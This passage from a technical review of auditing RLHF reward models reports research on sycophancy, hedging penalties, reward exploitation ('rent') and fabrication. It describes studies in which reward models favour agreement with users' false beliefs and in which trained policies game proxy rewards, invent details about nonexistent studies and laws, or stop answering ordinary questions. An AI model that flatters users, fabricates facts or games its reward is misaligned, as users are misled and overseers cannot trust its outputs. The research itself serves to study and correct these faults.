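A is half the difference between the last two gaps. For example, if the gaps are 0.8, 1.3 and 0.3, the bonus for agreement is 0.5. The correct answer still scores higher all three times, so a test that only counts reversed rankings would detect no sycophancy. If a reward model scored the correct answer only slightly higher, with a G of 0.1, a much smaller bonus would reverse its ranking. Rates of agreement therefore depend on how well a reward model separates correct answers from wrong ones, as well as on how much it rewards agreement.

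### Early evidence

Much of the later work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agrees with the user. They then scored the answers with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

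The preference model scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues defined difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true.

The 95 percent figure combines the effect of agreement with the effects of detail and persuasiveness, because the agreeing answer explains itself and the bare correction doesn't. Adding a bare agreement would have completed a two-by-two design that varied agreement and explanation separately. The explained corrections make a fairer comparison, but the agreeing answers still had an advantage because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. The study is therefore a stress test with unusually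 persuasive falsehoods, and the preference model failed it often enough to matter.

People had some of the same difficulty. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each explained correction with the agreeing answer. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so the agreement did not flatter them. They may have been unable to tell which persuasive answer was true. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest another reason, that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. They expect this to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but did not test the idea.

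Sharma and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, and a regression used these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

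People may favour agreement because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. The pairs that Sharma and colleagues analysed came from the first dataset.

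| Users' claims | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones in Anthropic's data, but stronger in Chatbot Arena. Because these claims differ in subject as well as validity, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim. It does show that a human reference rate for agreement depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when the data is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, yet a reward model can still learn from their choices that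 agreement is good in general.

### Five reward models and a user's suggestion

Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models with multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and recorded how often the reward model preferred that answer. A reward model unaffected by the suggestion would prefer the suggested answer 100 percent of the time when it was correct and 0 percent of the time when it was wrong.

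| Reward model | Agrees with a correct user | Agrees with a mistaken user | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 60.2% | 63.3% | −3.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 40.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 72.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 58.5 |

Even the best of the five models agreed with a mistaken user on almost a quarter of the questions it had got right. The last column shows how much agreement depended on whether the user's suggestion was true. For DeBERTa, this made almost no difference. AllenAI's reward model nearly always agreed with a correct user, but it also agreed with a mistaken one more than half the time.

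Some of these reversals have little to do with agreement. DeBERTa preferred the correct answer in every case before the user suggested anything, but in only 60.2 percent of cases when the user suggested that answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt apparently disturbs its rankings whatever the sentence contains. Many of its original successes may also have been due to chance. A control could add a sentence of similar length that suggests no answer, such as "I saw this question in a quiz". Reversals after that sentence would show how much of the effect comes from simply changing the prompt.

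How often the reward models sided with mistaken users depended heavily on the subject. AllenAI's reward model did so on 75.6 percent of school mathematics questions but on 26.5 percent of the questions in PlausibleQA, a dataset of factual questions with believable wrong answers. The Llama-based Skywork model did so on 51.0 and 11.7 percent, respectively.

Low agreement with mistaken users can also mean that a reward model ignores users. Fein and colleagues separately examined questions that each reward model got wrong, where a correct suggestion should help. The Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, which resisted mistaken users best, adopted the correct suggestion in 35 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. AllenAI's model did so in 70 to 96 percent. An auditor who reported only how often a reward model gives in to mistaken users would miss how often it ignores correct suggestions.

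Shapira and colleagues found similar problems on open-ended factual questions. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, which an average over all prompts could hide. On some of those prompts, the reward model might have scored the wrong answer higher even without the user's claim. Fein and colleagues filtered their questions to rule this out.

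### Reward models and LLM judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues used opinion questions that no fact settles, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o made the answers more agreeable by validating the user's view and mirroring their language. In the paper's printed example, the agreeable version also praises the question, so the edit can combine agreement, tone and praise.

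People preferred the agreeable version about half the time. The four reward models preferred it at a similar or slightly lower rate, while the three LLM judges preferred it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. The judges' instructions were only to pick the better answer, with no mention of support or agreement.

A judge's instructions can also lead it to reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so the examples don't show how common such rubrics are. An auditor should still read a judge's instructions before attributing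 its preference for flattery to the underlying model.

The reward models look much better than the LLM judges on average, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 percent of the pairs. Such disagreement is possible even when a model and people prefer the agreeable version equally often, and some is certain when their rates differ. If a judge prefers the agreeable version on 80 percent of pairs and people prefer it on 50 percent, they must disagree on at least 30 percent.

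A reward model can prefer agreement with the user as often as people do overall and still differ from them on many pairs. Suppose people prefer agreement on 80 percent of prompts where the user's opinion is reasonable and on 20 percent where it isn't. A reward model prefers agreement half the time in both groups, with no relation to people's choices. If the groups are the same size, both averages are 50 percent, but the reward model ignores whether the opinion is reasonable and picks a different response from people on half the pairs.

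The human labels account for some of the disagreement. On the same agreement measure as for length, the raters averaged 74.1 percent on the 85 pairs with a clear majority. Three people tossing coins would average 75 percent, so the majority on many of these pairs may reflect chance more than a shared preference. Since people's overall rate was close to 50 percent, a reward model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree on about half the pairs, and a disagreement rate of 40.6 percent is only modestly better. The gap between people and LLM judges is better established, because random votes on individual pairs can't easily explain a difference of 25 to 35 points in the overall rate.

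### Whether the reward depends on confident wording

Confident wording also needs a test that takes correctness into account. Fein and colleagues require the following order, from the highest reward to the lowest:

1. a direct correct answer
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. an incorrect answer with a hedge
4. a direct incorrect answer.

A hedge should therefore lower the reward for a correct answer and raise it for an incorrect one, but an incorrect answer should never score higher than a correct one. Fein and colleagues apply this standard to reward models capable of the task. They compare direct answers, which begin "The answer is", with hedged answers, which begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

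The first column of figures shows how often each reward model preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same wrong answer without the hedge. The second shows how much each model's accuracy fell when only the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Prefers the hedged wrong answer (range over four datasets) | Loss of accuracy in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 27–39% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
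| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

Overall, every reward model preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, the opposite of the expected result. The only exception on an individual dataset was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6 percent of the time. Hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one in only 26.5 percent of cases, so wording usually affected its choice more than correctness did.

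As with compliments, comparing several hedges with a neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the penalty comes from expressing doubt.

A reward model might reasonably penalise hedging only when it can identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by comparing direct and hedged versions of correct answers, separating the questions that the model had originally ranked correctly from those it had got wrong. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct version higher 99.7 percent of the time in the first group and 98.6 percent in the second, so its penalty for hedging barely depended on whether it had identified the correct answer. AllenAI's model came closer to the reasonable pattern on PlausibleQA, with figures of 84.6 and 23.5 percent.

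Another test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. The preferred label should be higher on questions the reward model can answer. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's ability to answer ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Skywork model based on Llama, so even the best model gave only a limited reward for confidence on questions it could answer.

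### When the doubt is unwarranted

Fein and colleagues' ordering takes into account whether an answer turned out to be right, but not whether the answerer had good reason to be sure. If an assistant that can multiply reliably says it isn't sure that 6 × 7 is 42, it gives the reader a false impression, and the ordering rightly puts its answer below the direct one. But the ordering also gives the highest place to an assistant that guesses at a question the evidence leaves open, states its guess as fact and happens to be right. That answer should score below the same guess with a hedge, by the principle that removing a justified doubt should lower the reward.

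The ordering also gives a hedged error a higher reward than an unhedged one, even when the answerer had no excuse for the mistake. Someone who writes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think 6 × 7 is 41" has warned the reader, so some extra reward is defensible. A large extra reward would let a policy reduce the penalty for careless mistakes by hedging them.

A reward model can't settle such cases one at a time, because it sees the text and not the answerer's reasons. Over many answers, though, a reward based on outcomes can still encourage honest doubt. Let p be the probability that the policy's answer is correct. Hedging costs it some reward, a, if the answer is right, and gains it some reward, b, if the answer is wrong. On average, hedging pays when

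(1 − p) × b > p × a, which is the same as p < b / (a + b).

In the invented scores below, both reward models follow the required order.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, correct | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hedged, correct | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Hedged, incorrect | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Direct, incorrect | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hedging pays when p is below | 75% | 25% |

Under Model 2, a policy with a 30 percent chance of being right has a higher expected reward if it states its answer flatly, although the answer is probably wrong. The order alone is too weak a requirement, so the auditor also has to decide how unsure a policy should be before hedging gives it a higher expected reward than a flat answer. Most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a more basic fault, because hedging lowered the reward for wrong answers as well as right ones. That makes b negative, so a flat answer has the higher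 expected reward however unsure the policy is.

An auditor can test whether the reward favors confident wording without judging whether any single hedge was warranted. The policy answers each question ten times, and the auditor groups the questions by how many of the answers are right. Adding a hedge to every answer should lower the average reward for questions with nine right answers and raise it for questions with three. Under Model 1, the average changes are −0.12 and +0.36, so both have the right sign. Under Model 2, they are −0.52 and −0.04, so it fails on the harder questions, where the reward should have risen.

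## What the checks predict about a model trained on the reward

An edit test shows how the reward changes when a text changes. Developers also need to know how often a policy trained on that reward will write such text. A short formula gives this frequency for an idealised version of training.

### From a reward gap to a change in odds

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy does. The objective is

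average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the policy moves away from π₀. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement.

Now define the distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

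β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The ideal policy is therefore π*, which weights each answer by its starting probability times exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this weighting as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula back to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

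Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the relative odds in the ideal policy by exp(3), or about 20. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same gap is a mild preference, with 57.4 percent of judges preferring A, or odds of 1.35 to 1. The factor in the ideal policy is much larger because the penalty raises those odds to the power 1/β, and 1.35 to the tenth power is about 20.

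The result also depends on how common the behaviour was at the start. Suppose a compliment adds exactly 0.3 to the reward of any answer and β is 0.1.

| Share of answers with a compliment before training | Share under the ideal policy |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

An auditor who wants to predict behaviour therefore needs the starting model's rate as well as the reward change. In the invented scores for the two-by-two flattery test, a compliment added 0.7 to wrong answers and 0.1 to correct ones, so the ideal policy would multiply the odds of flattery by about 1,100 when the answer is wrong and by 2.7 when it is right.

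### When answers of one kind score differently

Real attributes seldom add the same amount to every answer's reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the general case for agreement with a user's false belief. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers divided by the same average among correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, whether the odds rise or fall depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few very high scores can determine the result.

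In an invented example, every correction scores 0, 99 percent of agreeing answers score −0.2, and the other 1 percent score 1. Agreeing answers average −0.19, so an edit test that reports only averages would predict that training reduces agreement. That is correct at β = 1, where the odds of agreeing are multiplied by 0.84, but at β = 0.1 they are multiplied by about 220, so agreement increases. The auditor should look at the highest rewards in each group as well as the averages.

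Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule, but depends only on how the answers rank. It can make a behaviour at most n times as common, because at least one of the n answers has to contain it. If 1 percent of a model's answers contain flattery, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 percent, however large the reward for flattery is.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps predict the direction of change. Using one model's answers, they split prompts by whether agreeing with the user or correcting them had the higher average reward, then ran best-of-n selection on another model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This supports using the sign of a reward gap as a forecast, even for a different model's answers, but it doesn't test the size of the change.

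### What real training does with a reward gap

The formula can predict changes far larger than any real policy shows. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with β = 0.005 on rewards measured in standard deviations. By the formula, a reward gap of 0.3 would then multiply the odds by exp(60), a 27-digit number. Real training falls far short of this because it stops after a few hundred steps, the algorithm learns only from the answers it samples, and one network handles every prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the starting policy's answers all get similar rewards, regardless of what the ideal policy looks like.

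The penalty often works differently from the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several ways of estimating it during training. All but one gave gradients that were wrong on average, and two of those led to unstable or collapsing runs.

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy with a weaker preference than the reward model it was trained on. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference in the training data for a distinctive pattern, such as a short string of emojis, whenever the source document contained a rare marker. The trained policies became more likely to write the pattern when they saw the marker, but reinforcement learning had weakened the preference. The effect was visible only when averaged over many answers.

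The checks predict the direction of change more reliably when researchers change only the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward as a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours. They changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned three open models on those answers. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less made the models' answers more conservative, including on topics held out of training. A larger weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful and more harmful. The increase in harm came partly from the choice of prompts, because the researchers had kept only those for which the more helpful answer was the less safe one.

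Gaebler and colleagues also altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary neural reward models learned the bias, and so did the policies trained on them, which also gave more stereotyped film recommendations. An edit test about jobs would have found the bias in the reward model, but it might not have shown how far the bias would spread.

These experiments selected answers from a fixed pool, which puts much less pressure on the reward than long reinforcement learning does. Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning, once with a Mistral reward model and once with a version edited to depend less on surface features. Policies trained on the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained on the original, and their quality was judged to be similar.

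### How much of the gain was real

Wang and colleagues tracked reward models and policies over 600 training steps. They borrow the word "rent" from economics, where it can mean income a firm gets by pleasing a regulator instead of producing something useful. Here the policy is the firm and the reward model, which they call the proxy, is the regulator.

The policies and proxies came from small models of three families: Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 with about 1 billion each. The average score of two larger reward models, the Skywork-Reward-V2 versions built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, served as the reference for true quality and was also used to label the proxies' training pairs. The proxies' faults can therefore come only from what small models failed to learn from a limited number of pairs, not from careless human raters.

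For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama proxies in all four combinations and trained three policies for each. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so they gave it fewer training pairs to match the two proxies' accuracy. Both then ranked 79.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly and would score the same on an accuracy benchmark.

They put all rewards on a common scale, in standard deviations of the starting models' scores, and defined

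rent = proxy reward − reference reward.

The share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in the reference reward is 1 minus the ratio of the reference gain to the proxy gain. If training raises the proxy reward by 2.0 and the reference reward by 1.2, that share is 40 percent.

| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain not backed by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% |
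| Llama | Llama | 66% |

The reference reward rose early and then levelled off, while the proxy reward kept climbing. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the unbacked share rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600. The policies still improved overall, and two Gemma 4 judges preferred the trained Qwen policies' answers to the starting model's about two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues think the penalty prevented a collapse, and the reference reward did fall slightly in a run with a weaker penalty.

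Some of the unbacked gain would appear even if the policies had not learned to exploit the proxies. The proxies' scores correlate with the reference at about 0.71. If the relation is linear, an answer that scores one standard deviation higher on the proxy scores, on average, 0.71 standard deviations higher on the reference, which leaves 29 percent of the gain unbacked. Best-of-n selection, which involves no learning, left between 24 and 37 percent unbacked when it had moved about as far from the starting model as it could. The figures of 41 to 66 percent therefore combine measurement error with the effect of whatever the policies learned to exploit.

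Sharing a model family with the policy made little difference to how much the proxy was exploited in this way. Proxies gave about 0.1 standard deviations more rent to answers from their own family from the start, but training did not clearly widen that advantage. A fixed bonus for all of a policy's answers cancels when the proxy compares two of them. The amount of data used to train the proxy mattered much more. In best-of-64 selection, the unbacked share fell from 42 percent for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 17 percent for those trained on 80,000.

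### Eight deletions

To find out what the proxies were rewarding, Wang and colleagues ran edit tests on the policies' own answers. They first collected 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal reference rewards but very different proxy rewards, and had a language model describe the differences. They then wrote eight rules, each of which deletes one thing and leaves the remaining words alone:

- formatting
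- repeated sentences
- restatements of the prompt
- template phrases
- self-evaluation
- concluding summaries
- disclaimers
- lists of outside resources

Both the proxy and the reference scored every edited answer, and the fall in rent showed how much of the rent came from the deleted feature. This design avoids a difficulty with expected signs, because the auditor only has to determine whether the proxy values a summary more than the reference does, not how much the summary is worth.

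Together, the rules accounted for 30 percent of the added rent when both policy and proxy were Qwen, and for 6 to 12 percent in the other combinations. In the first case, formatting alone accounted for 35 percent, which is more than the total because concluding summaries contributed negatively, as the reference rewarded them more than the proxy did. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4 percent and resource lists for about 5 percent.

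Deleting these features barely changes length, so Wang and colleagues estimated length's role separately by comparing answers of different lengths to the same prompt. Length was associated with 14 to 30 percent of the added rent. The share was largest for Qwen policies trained on the Llama proxy, whose answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. This estimate is a correlation and overlaps with formatting. The rules and length together leave at least half of the added rent unexplained, which suggests that a list of surface features will miss much of what a policy learns.

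### Why a check before training can expire

With a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, formatting's share of the added rent rose from −20 percent at step 100 of training to +35 percent at step 600. The negative share means that the reference rewarded formatting more than the proxy did. In best-of-n selection from the starting model's answers, formatting carried no rent.

The proxy and the rule that deleted the formatting stayed the same throughout, and only the answers changed. The policy had presumably found kinds or amounts of formatting that the starting model seldom produced and the proxy overvalued. An auditor who tested formatting on the starting model's answers would have found nothing wrong, and one who tested at step 100 would have suspected the opposite fault. The early figure is a share of a small total, so its exact size means little, and the large late effect appeared in only one of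 the four combinations. Still, one case is enough to show that a proxy that passes on the starting model's answers may fail later in training. The auditor should apply the same edits to the policy's current answers at intervals during training, using the same prompts each time.

Formatting also increases in larger public models. Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat during training on tasks a program can check. This increase may not be a fault, since readers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred lists as much as the reward models did.

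### What a reward pays for and what it fails to detect

Wang and colleagues also tested two behaviours that no deletion rule can capture. To test for invention, they asked questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest answer is that the model can't verify the item. To test for sycophancy, they asked 300 factual questions with and without a user's suggestion. The first two columns below show the results without a suggestion.

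| Model | Correct | No answer | Invents details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

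The Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, and policies trained on it invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases. The starting models already did so most of the time, so training could not raise the rate much. The Llama proxy was equally accurate but changed behavior more. Policies trained on it mostly stopped inventing things, but they also stopped answering ordinary questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

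Neither proxy penalised agreement with a wrong suggestion. Answers that followed the suggestion scored between 0.21 lower and 0.18 higher than those that didn't, while the reference scored them 0.40 to 1.43 lower. The policies were about as sycophantic after training as before it. A wrong suggestion raised the share of definite answers that matched it by 57 percentage points in the starting Qwen model, and by 49 or 52 points after training.

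Under the ideal-policy formula, training multiplies the odds of a bad behaviour by more than 1 if the behaviour raises the reward, and by exactly 1 if the reward doesn't change, which leaves the behaviour as common as before. Both cases fail a check whose expected sign is "down", so the auditor should report which one occurred. An unchanged reward is still a problem because training doesn't reduce the behaviour, and the behaviour can even grow if it tends to accompany something that raises the reward. Wang and colleagues expect that sycophancy would grow under a proxy that rewarded agreement, and the best-of-n test by Shapira and colleagues supports this.

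Before training, the Llama proxy scored the Llama model's inventions 0.56 above its honest answers, so the simple prediction was that training on that proxy would increase invention. Instead, invention fell from 95 to 30 percent. The 0.56 figure is uncertain because only about 15 of the 300 answers were not inventions. Another reason for the mismatch is that the comparison left out a third option, deflecting the question. For the trained Qwen policies, the Llama proxy scored invention about half a standard deviation lower than the alternatives. A test of two behaviours predicts only how the balance between those two will shift, so an auditor should also include evasions that a policy might learn.

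The study's main weakness is its reference. Both Skywork models sometimes favored answers that agreed with mistaken users in the tests by Fein and colleagues, and synonym edits lowered their confidence in the audit by Zang and colleagues. The two models agree closely (correlation 0.925), but they come from one developer and probably share some errors. If the reference undervalues a good list, the study counts that list as rent. The Gemma judges, from a different developer, agreed with the reference on about 86 percent of pairs, so the reference is far from arbitrary. The policies are also very small by current standards, and a larger model might raise the same reward in other ways.

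### Whether failed edit tests predict worse policies

Zang and colleagues asked whether a reward model that fails their edit tests also trains worse policies. They took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy trained on clean data, and the other on prompts with typos, stray links and similar noise, plus instructions to write in the altered styles from the audit. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers, and was told to judge logic, accuracy and depth and ignore style.

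The riskier the reward model, the less often the policy trained on noisy data beat its counterpart trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.881). Comparing the two is a good feature of the design because a reward model that is poor in general will hurt both.

The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. The experiment used five reward models from each end of the range and left out the middle, where prediction is hardest. If the audit could only tell the two groups apart and ranked the five models within each group at random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The policies also trained on the benchmark that supplied the audit's test pairs. The experiment tested predictions of how much a particular kind of noise harms training when it is present, which is narrower than predicting how good a policy will be after ordinary training.

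### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

A reward model can also fail a check without any damage to the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that most RLHF uses. They analyse a simplified case with one prompt and exact gradients. When the answers share no features, training raises or lowers each answer's underlying score, from which the policy computes its probabilities, at the rate

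probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Two kinds of reward error are therefore harmless. If a bad answer gets the wrong reward but still scores below the policy's starting average, training still lowers its probability. If the policy almost never writes an answer, the first factor is close to zero, so a wrong reward for that answer has little effect over a limited period of training.

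An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20 percent, and everything else is worth −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy will concentrate on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, training pushes that answer down slightly from the start and the policy moves straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

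The same mechanism makes some seemingly small errors harmful. The policy can get stuck on a bad answer with a middling reward even if that answer never outscores a good one, so a ranking test would miss the problem.

In the error series, each added mistake lowers the reward a little, so a nearly correct answer keeps most of its reward. That score is fair, but the policy may stop improving there. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to meet two requirements at once, giving half the reward for each. When one requirement was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one, and rewarding only full success worked better. Partial credit can still be necessary when the policy almost never succeeds completely, because it would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from.

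There is little practical evidence for excusing failed checks on these grounds. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. They adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes in which every worse answer scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the trained policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

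Whether an error is harmless also depends on the policy. An answer that one policy almost never writes may be common in another, and it can become common in the first as training proceeds. Someone auditing a public reward model doesn't know which policies will be trained on it, so they should report every failure. A developer who knows the policy can measure how often it writes the kind of answer the reward model misjudges and whether those answers score above the policy's average, then deal first with failures that are both common and scored above average.

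## Correcting a failed check and testing again

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model scores padded answers too high. The developer can add training comparisons in which the concise version wins, reduce the weight of the comparisons that caused the error, or modify the trained model. Any of these can fix the failed check but make the model's scoring worse in other ways, so the developer has to repeat the audit with edited answers that weren't used in the fix.

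### What one more comparison does to the scores

A training method is monotone if adding a comparison in which answer A beats answer B always raises A's learned score and lowers B's. The usual methods are not monotone. The violations that Bareilles and colleagues saw in six Llama models occurred under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. A training step sometimes lowered the chosen answer's score and sometimes raised the rejected answer's.

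They use the name local pairwise monotonicity for the weaker property they proved, that a new comparison with a very small weight never narrows the preferred answer's lead. To see why the lead behaves better than the scores, let g(A) list how A's score responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Define

K(A, B) = g(A)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(B),

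which is large when the parameter changes that raise A's score also raise B's. Up to a common positive factor, the new comparison changes

- A's score by K(A, A) − K(A, B)
- B's score by K(A, B) − K(B, B)
- A's lead by K(A, A) − 2K(A, B) + K(B, B).

If the model is at a minimum of the loss where H is positive definite, the change in the lead can't be negative, but A's own score can fall. In the earlier example, where B's score is always twice A's, K(A, A), K(A, B) and K(B, B) are in the ratio 1:2:4, so A's score changes by −1 and B's by −2.

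Some models satisfy stronger conditions.

| Kind of model | Effect of comparisons favouring A over B | Can it score new answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss | A's lead over B does not shrink, if the added weight is small | Yes |
| Linear score from fixed features, with a penalty on large coefficients | A's lead over B does not shrink, whatever the added weight | Yes, as far as the features allow |
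| A separate parameter for every answer | A gains on every other answer | No |
| Linear model with a "diffusion prior" | A's score rises and B's falls, if the features meet certain conditions | Yes |

When every answer has its own parameter, a new comparison between A and B can affect a third answer only if other comparisons link that answer to A or B. The model therefore learns nothing about an answer that nobody has compared, even one almost identical to an answer that raters liked. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* introduced the model in the last row to avoid this trade-off, and reports better accuracy, especially when data are scarce. Large language models are unlikely to qualify for the stronger guarantees, because every individual score moves the right way only if K(A, A) is at least as large as K(A, B) for every other answer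 B, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

Monotonicity in the training comparisons doesn't determine whether the reward rises or falls with an attribute of the answer. For example, a model with a separate parameter for every answer is monotone in this sense, but it will still score padded answers higher if raters chose them.

When a developer adds comparisons to repair an attribute, the model can pass the edit test and still rank a good answer below a worse one. Suppose a concise answer scores 3.0, its padded version 3.4 and a worse rival 2.9. After training on the new pairs, the concise answer scores 2.6, the padded version 2.3 and the rival still 2.9. Padding now lowers the reward by 0.3, so the edit test passes, but the concise answer has dropped below the rival. Real repairs also use hundreds of new pairs and several passes over them, which adds far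 more weight than the proof allows.

### Adding pairs in which the attribute loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues linked the faults of their four reward models to the training data, in which raters had favoured answers with lists and, less strongly, jargon. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. On the edited test pairs, the five attributes had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

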